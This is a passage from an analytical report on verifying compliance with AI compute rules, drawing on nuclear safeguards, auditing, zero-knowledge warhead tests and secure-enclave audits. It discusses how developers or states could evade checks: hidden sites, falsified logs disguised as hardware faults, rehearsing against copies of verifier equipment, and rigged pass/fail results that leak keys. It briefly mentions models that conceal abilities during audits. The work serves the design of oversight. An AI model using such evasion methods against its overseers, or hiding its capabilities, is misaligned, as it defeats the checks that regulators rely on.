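Nuclear inspectors start from the amount of material that someone would have to steal to make a weapon. Suppose a plant has N containers, and a thief would have to falsify the records of at least d of them to get that amount. If inspectors measure n containers at random, each falsified one has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Inspectors decide what chance of missing the theft they will accept, call it β, and solve for n:

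n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

A plant might hold 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each with 60 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms as a significant quantity, so a thief would need to take material from at least two cylinders. For a 5% chance of missing the theft, the IAEA's formula says to inspect 500 × (1 − √0.05), or 389 cylinders. An exact calculation gives 388. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* finds that, in all cases relevant to inspections, the exact method never needs more samples than the formula and needs at most three fewer.

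The thief could instead take 0.75 kilograms from each of 100 cylinders. Fifteen measurements would then be enough to include an affected cylinder with 95% probability, but each affected cylinder would be only 1.25% short. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the IAEA procedure, in which inspectors treat a cylinder as falsified only if the measured and declared amounts differ by more than three standard deviations of the measurement. An instrument with a 2% standard deviation would detect a 1.25% shortage less than 1% of the time, while one with a 0.1% standard deviation would almost always detect it. Inspectors therefore measure many items roughly to find large thefts from a few containers, and measure a few items precisely to find small thefts from many.

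An operator could also overstate every item by too little to reliably set off an alarm. Suppose the instrument has a standard deviation of 1%, the operator overstates each item by 0.5%, and inspectors measure 100 items. At least one item would set off an alarm 46% of the time, compared with 13% at an honest plant, so the alarms are not very informative. But if the errors are independent, the average of the 100 differences has a standard deviation of only 0.1%, and an alarm set at three standard deviations of that average would catch the operator 98% of the time. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* studies plans that add a combined test like this to the item-by-item tests. An AI regulator could use such a test to catch a developer that slightly overstated the chip-hours of every job.

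Thieves can also combine small amounts from different places. Bevill and colleagues calculated the chance that inspectors would detect a theft at a plant, using invented but realistic figures. The thief's best plan was to take about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium, which inspectors would detect 11.2% of the time. If the thief took everything from the enriched cylinders, the chance of detection would rise to about 16%, because the theft would involve at least two cylinders. An inspector who plans separately for each type of material may therefore overestimate the overall chance of detection.

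IAEA sampling plans also assume that similar items contain equal amounts of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and an operator empties as few items as possible. AI jobs vary much more than uranium cylinders. If the developer ran 10,000 jobs in the month and one of them was the training run, a random sample of 300 jobs would have a 3% chance of including it. The regulator should sample chip-hours instead, because the training run used about half of them.

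### Why a clean result doesn't bring certainty

A detection probability measures how often a check would expose a violation if there were one, but the regulator wants to know how likely a violation is after a check finds nothing. To calculate that from the detection probability with Bayes' rule, the regulator also needs a prior, which is the probability it gave to a violation before checking.

Suppose the prior is 10% and the regulator's checks catch 99.9% of violations in declared work. Among 10,000 such developers, 1,000 are violating the rule. If every violation is in declared work, the checks catch 999 of them. One violator and 9,000 honest developers pass, so a developer that passes has a 1 in 9,001 chance of violating the rule, or about 0.01%.

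Now suppose that half the violations are somewhere the checks don't look, such as an undeclared site. The checks catch almost all of the 500 violators in declared work, but the other 500 pass. The probability of a violation after a clean result is then

500.5 ÷ (500.5 + 9,000) ≈ 5.3%.

Better checks of declared work would hardly help. Even perfect checks would leave the probability at about 5.3%, and repeating them every month would not reduce it, because they would still miss violations at undeclared sites. A search that found only half of those sites would lower it to 2.7%. A regulator in this position should spend any additional money on the search.

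The answer also depends heavily on the prior. A government that initially saw a 50% chance that its rival was cheating would still see a 33% chance after the same clean result. Two governments can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to trust the other side.

Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in compliance as a level a verifier might accept. The regulator in this example was that confident before it checked anything. Its prior may have been so favourable partly because the developer expected to be checked, so the regulator can't conclude that checking is unnecessary.

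### What a second layer adds

Two independent checks that each miss 10% of violations will together miss only 1%. But one fault may defeat both checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If there is a 5% chance of this, the probability of missing a violation is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.1%, while keeping two checks and cutting the chance of the shared fault from 5% to 1% would reduce it to 2%. The regulator would therefore gain more by making its two checks less alike than by adding another.

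Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and the confidence these provide together depends heavily on how independent they are. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, a violation would escape all six 1.6% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work all rely on people who know about the violation and are willing to talk. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence may defeat all three. If those three are counted as one layer, only four layers remain, and a violation would escape them all 6% of the time.

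Layers reinforce each other only if they cover the same kind of violation. Three excellent checks of declared work won't expose a hidden site. Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the weakest part of a scheme roughly determines its strength. If a regulator would catch 99.9% of violations in declared work but only 30% of violations at hidden sites, a well-informed violator will use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of detection.

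More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of two independent checks misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers. If the regulator investigates when either check flags a developer, it misses 1% of violations but investigates nearly 10% of honest developers. If it investigates only when both do, it investigates just 0.25% of honest developers but misses 19% of violations.

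### The auditors' formula

Financial auditors use a similar multiplication to decide how much testing to do:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error would get into a company's accounts if nobody were checking. Control risk is the chance that the company's own procedures would fail to correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen. If the auditor estimates the first two at 40% and 50% and will accept an audit risk of 5%, its tests can have up to a 25% chance of missing an error that remains. If the company's controls were worse, the auditor would have to test more.

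Multiplying the three risks works best for honest mistakes, because a clerk's typing error doesn't weaken the company's controls or make the auditor less alert. Fraud by senior managers can weaken both the controls and the audit, because managers can order staff to bypass a control and can prepare false documents for the auditor. Suppose the inherent risk of such fraud is 5%. Using the same control and detection risks as before, the auditor would put the chance of an undetected fraud at about 0.6%. But if the managers can bypass every control and the auditor accepts their false documents 80% of the time, the chance is 4%, more than six times as high.

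International auditing standards require auditors to treat the possibility that managers will override controls as a significant risk at every company. An AI regulator should do the same. A developer's internal compliance team may catch an engineer who files a training job under the wrong product, but it offers much less protection if the chief executive ordered the mislabelling.

### When honest developers fail

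If each check has a 1% chance of failing a true entry, 300 checks of an honest log will produce at least one failure 95% of the time. Three hundred perfect checks of a log with 1% false entries would do so equally often, so a regulator that knows only that something failed has almost no evidence about whether the log is honest.

The regulator could tolerate a few failures. An honest log would produce three on average, so the regulator might investigate only if there were eight or more, which would happen to an honest developer about 1% of the time. But a developer that falsified 1% of its entries would produce six failures on average and stay below eight about three-quarters of the time. To detect a small share of false entries, the regulator needs checks that fail honest entries at a rate much lower than that share.

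False alarms also accumulate across developers. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 developers, one of which is cheating, and its monthly check catches a cheating developer 95% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 5% of the time. The regulator can expect about one correct alarm and five false ones each month, so any given alarm has only a 16% chance of being correct. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the developer, the chance rises to 78%.

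The regulator therefore has to know how often honest hardware makes mistakes, and estimates vary widely. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one of which found up to about 1 error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to about 30. At the higher rate, the 10,000 chips would produce about 0.2 errors in a month. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, however, thought that chips might make 100 to 1,000 silent errors during a $100 million training run. These figures cover different kinds of error, so both could be right. The regulator could measure the rate by running many jobs it knows to be honest on the same hardware before setting its tolerance.

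### Telling a fault from cheating

When a check fails, the regulator can start by repeating it. If the fault was in the regulator's own re-run, a second attempt will probably match the developer's record. But if the original chip made an error, the record contains the wrong result, and every repeat will fail, just as it would if the developer had falsified the entry.

The pattern of failures may then help the regulator tell random hardware errors from false entries. Hardware errors should affect training and serving alike, and occur more often on chips that fail in other ways. False entries are more likely to cluster where they help the developer, such as in jobs labelled "serving". But a developer that knows how the regulator tells the two apart could spread its false entries across many machines, or blame them on a few chips that really are faulty.

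Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps for ambiguous findings:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site, team or activity more intensively, for example by checking a larger sample.
3. With the prover's cooperation, it uses more intrusive methods, such as letting more people inspect the prover's records directly.
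4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. It imposes part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that the prover can't carry out a large violation through many small, doubtful ones.

Suppose three of the 300 entries fail and the developer blames faulty chips. The regulator could check another 3,000 entries from machines with no record of faults. It should find about 30 false entries if the rate is 1%, but very few if the developer was telling the truth.

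The confidence that a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. Let A be the harm done by acting against an honest developer and B the harm done by failing to act against a violator. If the probability of a violation is p, acting does less expected harm than waiting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, or

p > A ÷ (A + B).

If missing a violation would do €100 million of harm and an unnecessary investigation would do €1 million, the regulator should investigate once the probability of a violation passes about 1%. If shutting down an honest developer's site would do €50 million of harm, the regulator should wait until that probability reaches 33% before ordering a shutdown. The 5.3% probability that remains after the clean result above would therefore justify further investigation but not a shutdown.

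### Deterring a violator

A check that catches only some violations may still deter most of them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) studies this possibility for cryptographic protocols. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, so a protocol can deter it without making cheating impossible, as long as the other party is likely enough to detect the cheating.

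If the violator keeps its gain even when caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when

detection probability × penalty > gain.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €1 billion could gain €10 million by avoiding its duties under the EU AI Act. The maximum fine would be €30 million, so a detection probability above one in three should deter the developer if it expects to be fined the maximum. California's maximum fine of $1 million could not by itself deter a violation worth $10 million, even if detection were certain, though the developer might also fear for its reputation.

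A verifier is more likely to catch a violation that takes a long time. If independent monthly checks each have a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance of detecting it within a year is 72%.

But deterrence depends on how likely the violator thinks detection is. The diesel scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, yet the prospect of such losses didn't prevent the cheating. The official tests failed to reveal it for years, so the people responsible may have thought discovery very unlikely. A prover that can build a copy of the verifier's equipment may also practise on it until confident of defeating the real checks. To deter violations, a verifier may have to show in public tests that its checks work, while keeping the choice of samples secret.

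A violator may also expect to pass off its violation as a fault. If a verifier notices half of all violations but can prove intent in only a fifth of those, the chance of a penalty is 10%.

Deterrence fails if the expected gain is larger than any penalty the other side could impose. A government might think this is the case if it believed that winning an AI race would make it immune to sanctions. Leaders who expect to lose power anyway may not care about a penalty that arrives in three years. A penalty also doesn't deter an engineer who breaks a rule by accident.

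### Detecting a violation in time

Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, gave the best-known answer to how much verification is enough. In 1988 he told the Senate that verification of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, a verifier may miss violations too small to matter militarily, but even a perfectly accurate check is inadequate if its result comes too late to respond.

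The standard requires governments to agree on which violations matter. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed new radars that warn of missile attack only at the edges of a country, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The radar was never finished, and Americans disagreed about how much the violation mattered. Some saw a minor breach, while others thought a government willing to break the treaty so openly couldn't be trusted on anything else. On the second view, even a violation with little military value is significant, because it should change the verifier's prior.

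Fred Iklé had raised a different objection in *After Detection – What?* (1961). Detecting a violation achieves little unless the injured government is willing to respond, and it may hesitate because the evidence is disputed, the response is expensive or its allies disagree. Nitze's standard requires detecting a violation in time to respond, but inspectors can't make a government willing to do so.

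The IAEA had to turn a similar standard into numbers. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical experts worked on this for several years and submitted estimates in 1977. They defined four goals: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect a loss of 8 kilograms within about a month. The calculation for the Rokkasho plant showed that measurements may not be able to meet such a goal.

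AI regulators could set the same four goals. Under the EU AI Act, the amount that matters for the declared run is the 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations between it and the threshold. Time is less pressing, because the Commission can still impose duties and fines months after a model goes on sale, though these won't undo any harm the model has already done. A slow, thorough audit could therefore be an effective way to verify compliance with this law.

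An agreement between rival states to limit AI training would be much harder to verify effectively. Physicists have established how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has established how much computing is dangerous, and that amount may fall. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will rapidly increase what developers can do with the same computing.

The verifier would also have less time. Suppose the agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a state has 5,000 hidden chips, which could complete such a run in about 58 days. If the checks that could expose the site were monthly, up to 30 days might pass before the next one. If the investigation then took three weeks and the governments needed another two weeks to agree on a response, they might not act until day 65, about a week after the run had finished. With weekly checks, they would act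 within 42 days. Daily checks would save only six more days, because the investigation and the governments' decision would still take 35. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that faster detection is worth much once discussions take longer than the checks.

A state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish the run in about three days, before the governments had met. To respond in time, the verifier would have to act on an earlier sign, such as chips disappearing from a register. Similarly, the IAEA watches for missing plutonium because once a state has built a bomb, it is too late to prevent it. An agreement on AI could make it a violation for a state to be unable to show where its chips are, even if no one can prove what the chips have been doing.

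## What does stronger verification cost, in money and in secrecy?

If states had to show where all their chips were, someone would have to pay for the registers, seals and inspectors. But secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. A developer or government that could easily afford a check may still refuse it because of what the verifier might learn.

### What it might cost

Few of the available cost figures for verifying AI come from finished work. The table assumes that each of the 10,000 chips in the running example costs $30,000, including its share of servers and cabling, so the site's hardware costs $300 million.

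| Arrangement | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 audit | $300,000–600,000 | Loose estimate by Brundage and colleagues |
| Level 2 audit | About $1 million or more | The same |
| Level 3 or 4 audit | Several million dollars a year | The same, for audits that nobody could yet carry out |
| Embedded evaluation by Anthropic and Accenture | At least $200 million a year for each company | Announced plan |
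| Network taps and a secure evaluation room | Under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% (here $30 million and $3 million) | Cankaya's design target |
| Making a $100 million training run provable | 2–10% extra | Engineering estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Nuclear safeguards | Under €335,000 a year per site | Upper limit from the IAEA's regular budget |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their figures. They think audits could become cheaper through automation and by spreading the cost of tools over many audits. But they expect auditors to need more computing as the consequences of missing a problem grow, which might cancel the savings. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more than the estimate for a level 3 or 4 audit. The figures don't contradict each other, because their plan covers different work, including testing models and safeguards.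 Still, the gap suggests that the price of continuous outside scrutiny is largely a guess.

The nuclear figure at least comes from an inspectorate that has operated for decades. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA's regular operating budget for 2025 was €435.8 million, or about €335,000 per site if divided among 1,300 sites. The regular budget's actual spending on safeguards is lower, because it also funds work on subjects such as food safety and nutrition. Spending also varies widely between sites, since a small laboratory needs far less attention than a plant that separates plutonium.

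Cankaya's figures are design requirements, based on what governments and companies might accept. Nobody has built the whole system, so nobody knows whether it can meet them.

An audit's price depends only partly on the number of chips, because a random sample doesn't have to grow with the log. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the declared training run cost about $7.2 million. A $1 million audit would add 14% to that, but only about 0.14% for a developer that spent $700 million on training. Even if the larger company needed a much more expensive audit, a fixed requirement would probably add a larger percentage to small developers' training costs.

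### What 100 chips could prove in a day

A verifier that relies on zero-knowledge proofs can calculate in advance how much confidence a given amount of computing will provide. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 AI chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Proving one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model takes one chip about 803 seconds, so it can produce about 108 proofs a day.

Suppose the operator sets aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the total, to make proofs. They can check about 10,800 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, a non-compliant share above

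1 − 0.05^(1/10,800) ≈ 0.028%.

At $2 per chip-hour, the 100 chips would cost about $1.8 million a year. A single chip could make the same number of proofs in 100 days, but the verifier would learn only the average over those 100 days, and much later.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The operator has committed to every request and answer, and can't influence the random draw.
- One proof covers a whole request by running the finished text through the model once, and the average request takes no longer to prove than the one behind the 803-second figure.
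- A proof exposes every kind of violation that the verifier cares about. In fact, it can show that the declared model produced an answer, but not that the customer used the answer legally.

Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips for the same result. If proving time grew in direct proportion to size, that model would need 10,000 chips, or 5% of the total.

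Proofs for even 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests would cover about 4.8 million requests a day. A verifier could therefore catch an operator that secretly gave one customer in a hundred a different model, but would almost certainly miss one person using the model to plan an attack.

Some methods need less computing because they offer weaker guarantees or require other assumptions. Scaramuzza and colleagues discuss Priveri, a system in which several organisations compute a model's answer together without any of them seeing all the private data. The system mixes in test inputs at random to detect a substituted model. This takes much less computing than a full proof, but the organisations could defeat the check by colluding.

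### What a check can expose, and to whom

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can remove its safeguards. A competitor that learns how a developer trained the model may save months of experiments. Customers' requests can contain medical questions or business plans. Detailed security documents show an attacker where to start. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on the answers.

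These secrets could reach competitors, criminals or foreign intelligence agencies. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor that works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Some disclosures may be illegal, because privacy laws limit who can see certain data and export controls may prevent a company from showing technical information to foreign auditors.

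Governments could start with the less sensitive facts. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer's most valuable secrets are in its records of how it uses its chips, and mostly not in its records of how many it owns. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. States may therefore accept a chip register, which inspectors need in order to find undeclared sites, more easily than access to training code.

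Crude instruments also reveal less. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, makes this point about power sensors. A state might refuse a device that reads its data but accept a meter that can roughly distinguish training from serving, although the verifier would then have to tolerate a larger margin of error.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host controls some of what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. The host can also limit how many rooms inspectors enter, while letting them choose which ones. If inspectors may enter five of twenty rooms and one contains a violation, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. For anything covered, they depend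 on the host's explanation unless the host can settle their concern another way.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from company mergers. In a merger, a "clean team" may read the other company's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The team works in a "clean room", a guarded office or an isolated computer system. An AI company could also give auditors monitored laptops, or divide the audit so that each auditor sees only part of the company.

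These arrangements protect the company but somewhat weaken the audit. Auditors who each see one part may not notice that the parts contradict each other. A company that monitors the auditors' laptops can see which files interest them and may guess what they will ask for next, so they need a separate private system for their own notes and test questions.

A developer can manage access remotely as well. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an outside evaluator examined an AI developer's training data using the nonprofit's software, PySyft:

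1. The evaluator studied mock data with the same structure as the real data but with invented values.
2. It wrote a program to analyse the data and tested the program on the mock data.
3. The developer reviewed the program before it ran on the real data.
4. The evaluator received the results without direct access to the data.

The evaluator had to trust that the program ran on all the training data. If the developer had committed to the data before seeing the program, it couldn't have removed embarrassing files afterward, although it could have left them out from the start.

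Results can also reveal information about individuals. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how four outside researchers sent queries to the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The software could limit what anyone could infer about one user by adding random noise to the answers, a method called differential privacy. More noise protects users better but makes small effects harder to find.

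### Only pass or fail

An information barrier, such as the box with a green and a red light in nuclear inspections, reveals even less. Baker and colleagues describe an equivalent for AI, in which a program runs the verifier's secret tests on the developer's secret model and reports only "pass" or "fail". Both sides examine the program beforehand. For example, the program can let the tests query the model but not read individual weights.

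A dishonest verifier could still rig the results to carry information. The weights in the running example fill 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Copying them at one bit per result would take more than 4,000 years, even with a million pass-or-fail results a day. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, so 256 rigged results would be enough to reveal one. The developer should therefore limit the number of checks and keep valuable keys where the program cannot read them.

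The verifier could show its tests to the developer to prove that they are harmless. Baker and colleagues warn that this would make cheating easier, because the developer could prepare a model to pass the tests. If the tests stay secret, the developer has to trust the limits built into the program. Either way, the verifier has to trust the program, because the program is all it sees.

A bare "fail" could also result from a broken rule, a faulty chip or a badly written test, so the two sides need to agree in advance how much more information the developer will release after a failure.

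### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Physicists have found a way to avoid recording the secret. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston considered an inspector who has one warhead known to be genuine and wants to know whether another is identical. A neutron beam passes through each object to detectors behind it, and the pattern of neutrons reaching them would normally reveal the warhead's internal design.

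To hide the pattern, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 600 at another. The host loads about 700 into the first and 400 into the second, so both finish near 1,000. A genuine warhead produces about the same total at every detector, and the inspector learns nothing about its design. If a fake adds 450 counts at the first detector, the total is 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so an excess of 150 would stand out.

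The starting counts need some random variation too. If the host loaded exactly 700 every time, only the last 300 counts would vary, and the inspector could repeat the test and work out the design from the size of the variation.

The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the known warhead and which on the one being checked. If the host has prepared one set for a genuine warhead and the other for a fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use each set on the wrong warhead and expose the difference. After five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%.

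Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they needed no hackable electronics. Matching patterns gave nearly uniform readings, and the measurements could distinguish patterns that differed. The experiment supports the physics, but it didn't involve real warheads or a host trying to cheat.

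The method also depends on the first warhead being genuine. If the host supplies a fake for comparison, identical fakes will pass every test. Inspectors might reduce this risk by choosing a warhead at random from a missile in service, but would then have to guard it until the test. AI auditors need a reliable reference too. Comparing hashes can show that customers use the same model the auditor tested, but not whether the auditor tested it properly.

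### A room both sides watch

Checking an AI job usually requires a computer to process the actual data. Cankaya's network taps therefore come with a secure evaluation room in the data centre, perhaps as small as three racks of servers, where the two sides check a sample of the traffic:

1. The verifier sends its choice of hashes into the room over a one-way optical link, which has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other.
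2. The prover supplies the matching data, and each side's computers check them against the hashes.
3. Each side uses a small, simple computer to give the work to fast AI chips. It doesn't tell the chips what result the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't simply repeat that result.
4. The simple computers compare the new results with the claim and with each other.
5. The conclusion leaves through the prover's equipment, which removes hidden signals. Both sides can check what was sent.

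The prover doesn't have to trust the verifier's computers to keep secrets, because it controls the channels that carry data out of the room. But it has to be sure that data can't leak out in other ways, such as through faint radio signals or changes in the power supply. A leak here would be worse than a leak of the same size elsewhere in the data centre, because the verifier's programmable computers work directly with weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could matter. The room's small size makes it easier to guard.

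The verifier has to trust its own simple computer and the people who protect it. If both sides bought parts from the same supplier, one fault could make their results agree when both are wrong. The two sides also have to agree on a program for judging the data. A program can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors for such questions. Both sides would then have to trust the systems' judgement as well as their security.

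### Audits inside protected hardware

Commercial chips can already provide a smaller version of such a room. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses a protected area of a processor:

1. The auditor and regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The protected area starts, creates encryption keys and signs a report on its software.
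3. After checking the report, the developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the tests.
4. The program runs the tests and produces one combined result.
5. A signed statement linking the model, the tests and the result goes into a public log.
6. Customers can later check that the model answering them matches the one in the log.

The last step helps prevent a developer from passing the audit with one model and selling another.

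Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype, $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The prototype thus cost about 48 times as much to use as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but its price table shows that this is the ratio for the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on graphics chips with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the normal price.

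They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on one standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. If a developer sells the full model, an auditor that tested the compressed one has to assume that the difference doesn't affect the audit's conclusion.

The participants have to trust the company that makes the hardware. They could reduce this dependence by running the audit separately on hardware from several makers, which would make the result more reliable but also make the model more likely to leak. Suppose each of three makers' products has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. An attacker would have to control all three to make them agree on a false result, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. But one compromised product is enough to leak the model, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is compromised.

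Early trials avoided this danger by using nothing secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, that used a proprietary model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with unpublished questions. According to these accounts by the participants, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

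This helps guard against a developer that might train on test questions, deliberately or by accident. However, the protected chips ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the hardware could keep secrets from the company that operated it. Researchers with physical access had broken similar protections in 2025. A government that thought Google would attack its own chips could not rely on this arrangement alone.

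*AViD Workshop 2026* describes current protected hardware as generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Auditors may also want more than test scores. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected computing, describes a design from the think tank Pour Demain for recording a model's internal values and changing them during tests. Such access could help an auditor find abilities that a model conceals. But internal values reveal much more than a single score, so the developer has to trust the controls on what may leave the hardware.

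### When verification becomes surveillance

A system that searches every AI conversation for misuse could also help a government watch its critics. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Even if the first verifier is honest, a later government could inherit the equipment and change the rules.

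Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. The proposal would require every request to pass through approved access controls, safety filters and logging in protected hardware, instead of having officials read conversations. Outsiders could check which software was running without seeing what users wrote. But users would still need to know what the filter blocks and who can open the logs, because a government could use even a perfectly private filter to suppress criticism.

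Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt most universities, small companies and home computers. However, someone could then run a stolen copy of a powerful model on a small number of chips without the verifier noticing. Extending the rules to catch this would mean monitoring far more people who had done nothing wrong.

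Some verification equipment could also be used to punish. If chips need a renewed licence to run at full speed, whoever issues the licences can disable a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. If three of five parties had to agree, no single party could shut down a data centre or block a shutdown that the others supported. This protection depends more on the parties' independence than on their number, because it fails if one government controls three of the five.

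Even checks that rely on people can be abused. A state could use interviews to identify dissidents, and Baker and colleagues warn that improved lie-detection technology could be misused. They propose confidential whistleblower programmes limited to violations of the agreement. Staff could then report a secret training run without being encouraged to report colleagues' opinions.

### How much the 10,000 chips have to reveal

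If the site's total is reliable, a level 2 audit could settle the main question for the declared month fairly inexpensively, for roughly $1 million. It would confirm the tenth of the declared serving needed to rule out a crossing. But the auditor would learn the customers' names, which some contracts may forbid the developer to disclose.

The developer could reveal less by spending more on verification. With network taps and a secure evaluation room, the regulator could confirm, without reading the declared answers, that the site had produced them. Under Cankaya's target, the equipment would cost less than $30 million, ideally less than $3 million, and it could be reused for later checks. The regulator still would not know whether customers had requested the answers or the developer had generated them to train another model.

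To rule that out, someone still has to find out who the customers are. The developer can choose an auditor bound by strict confidentiality rules, and the auditor can keep the names from the regulator. The regulator then has to trust the auditor on this point, which the equipment can't check.
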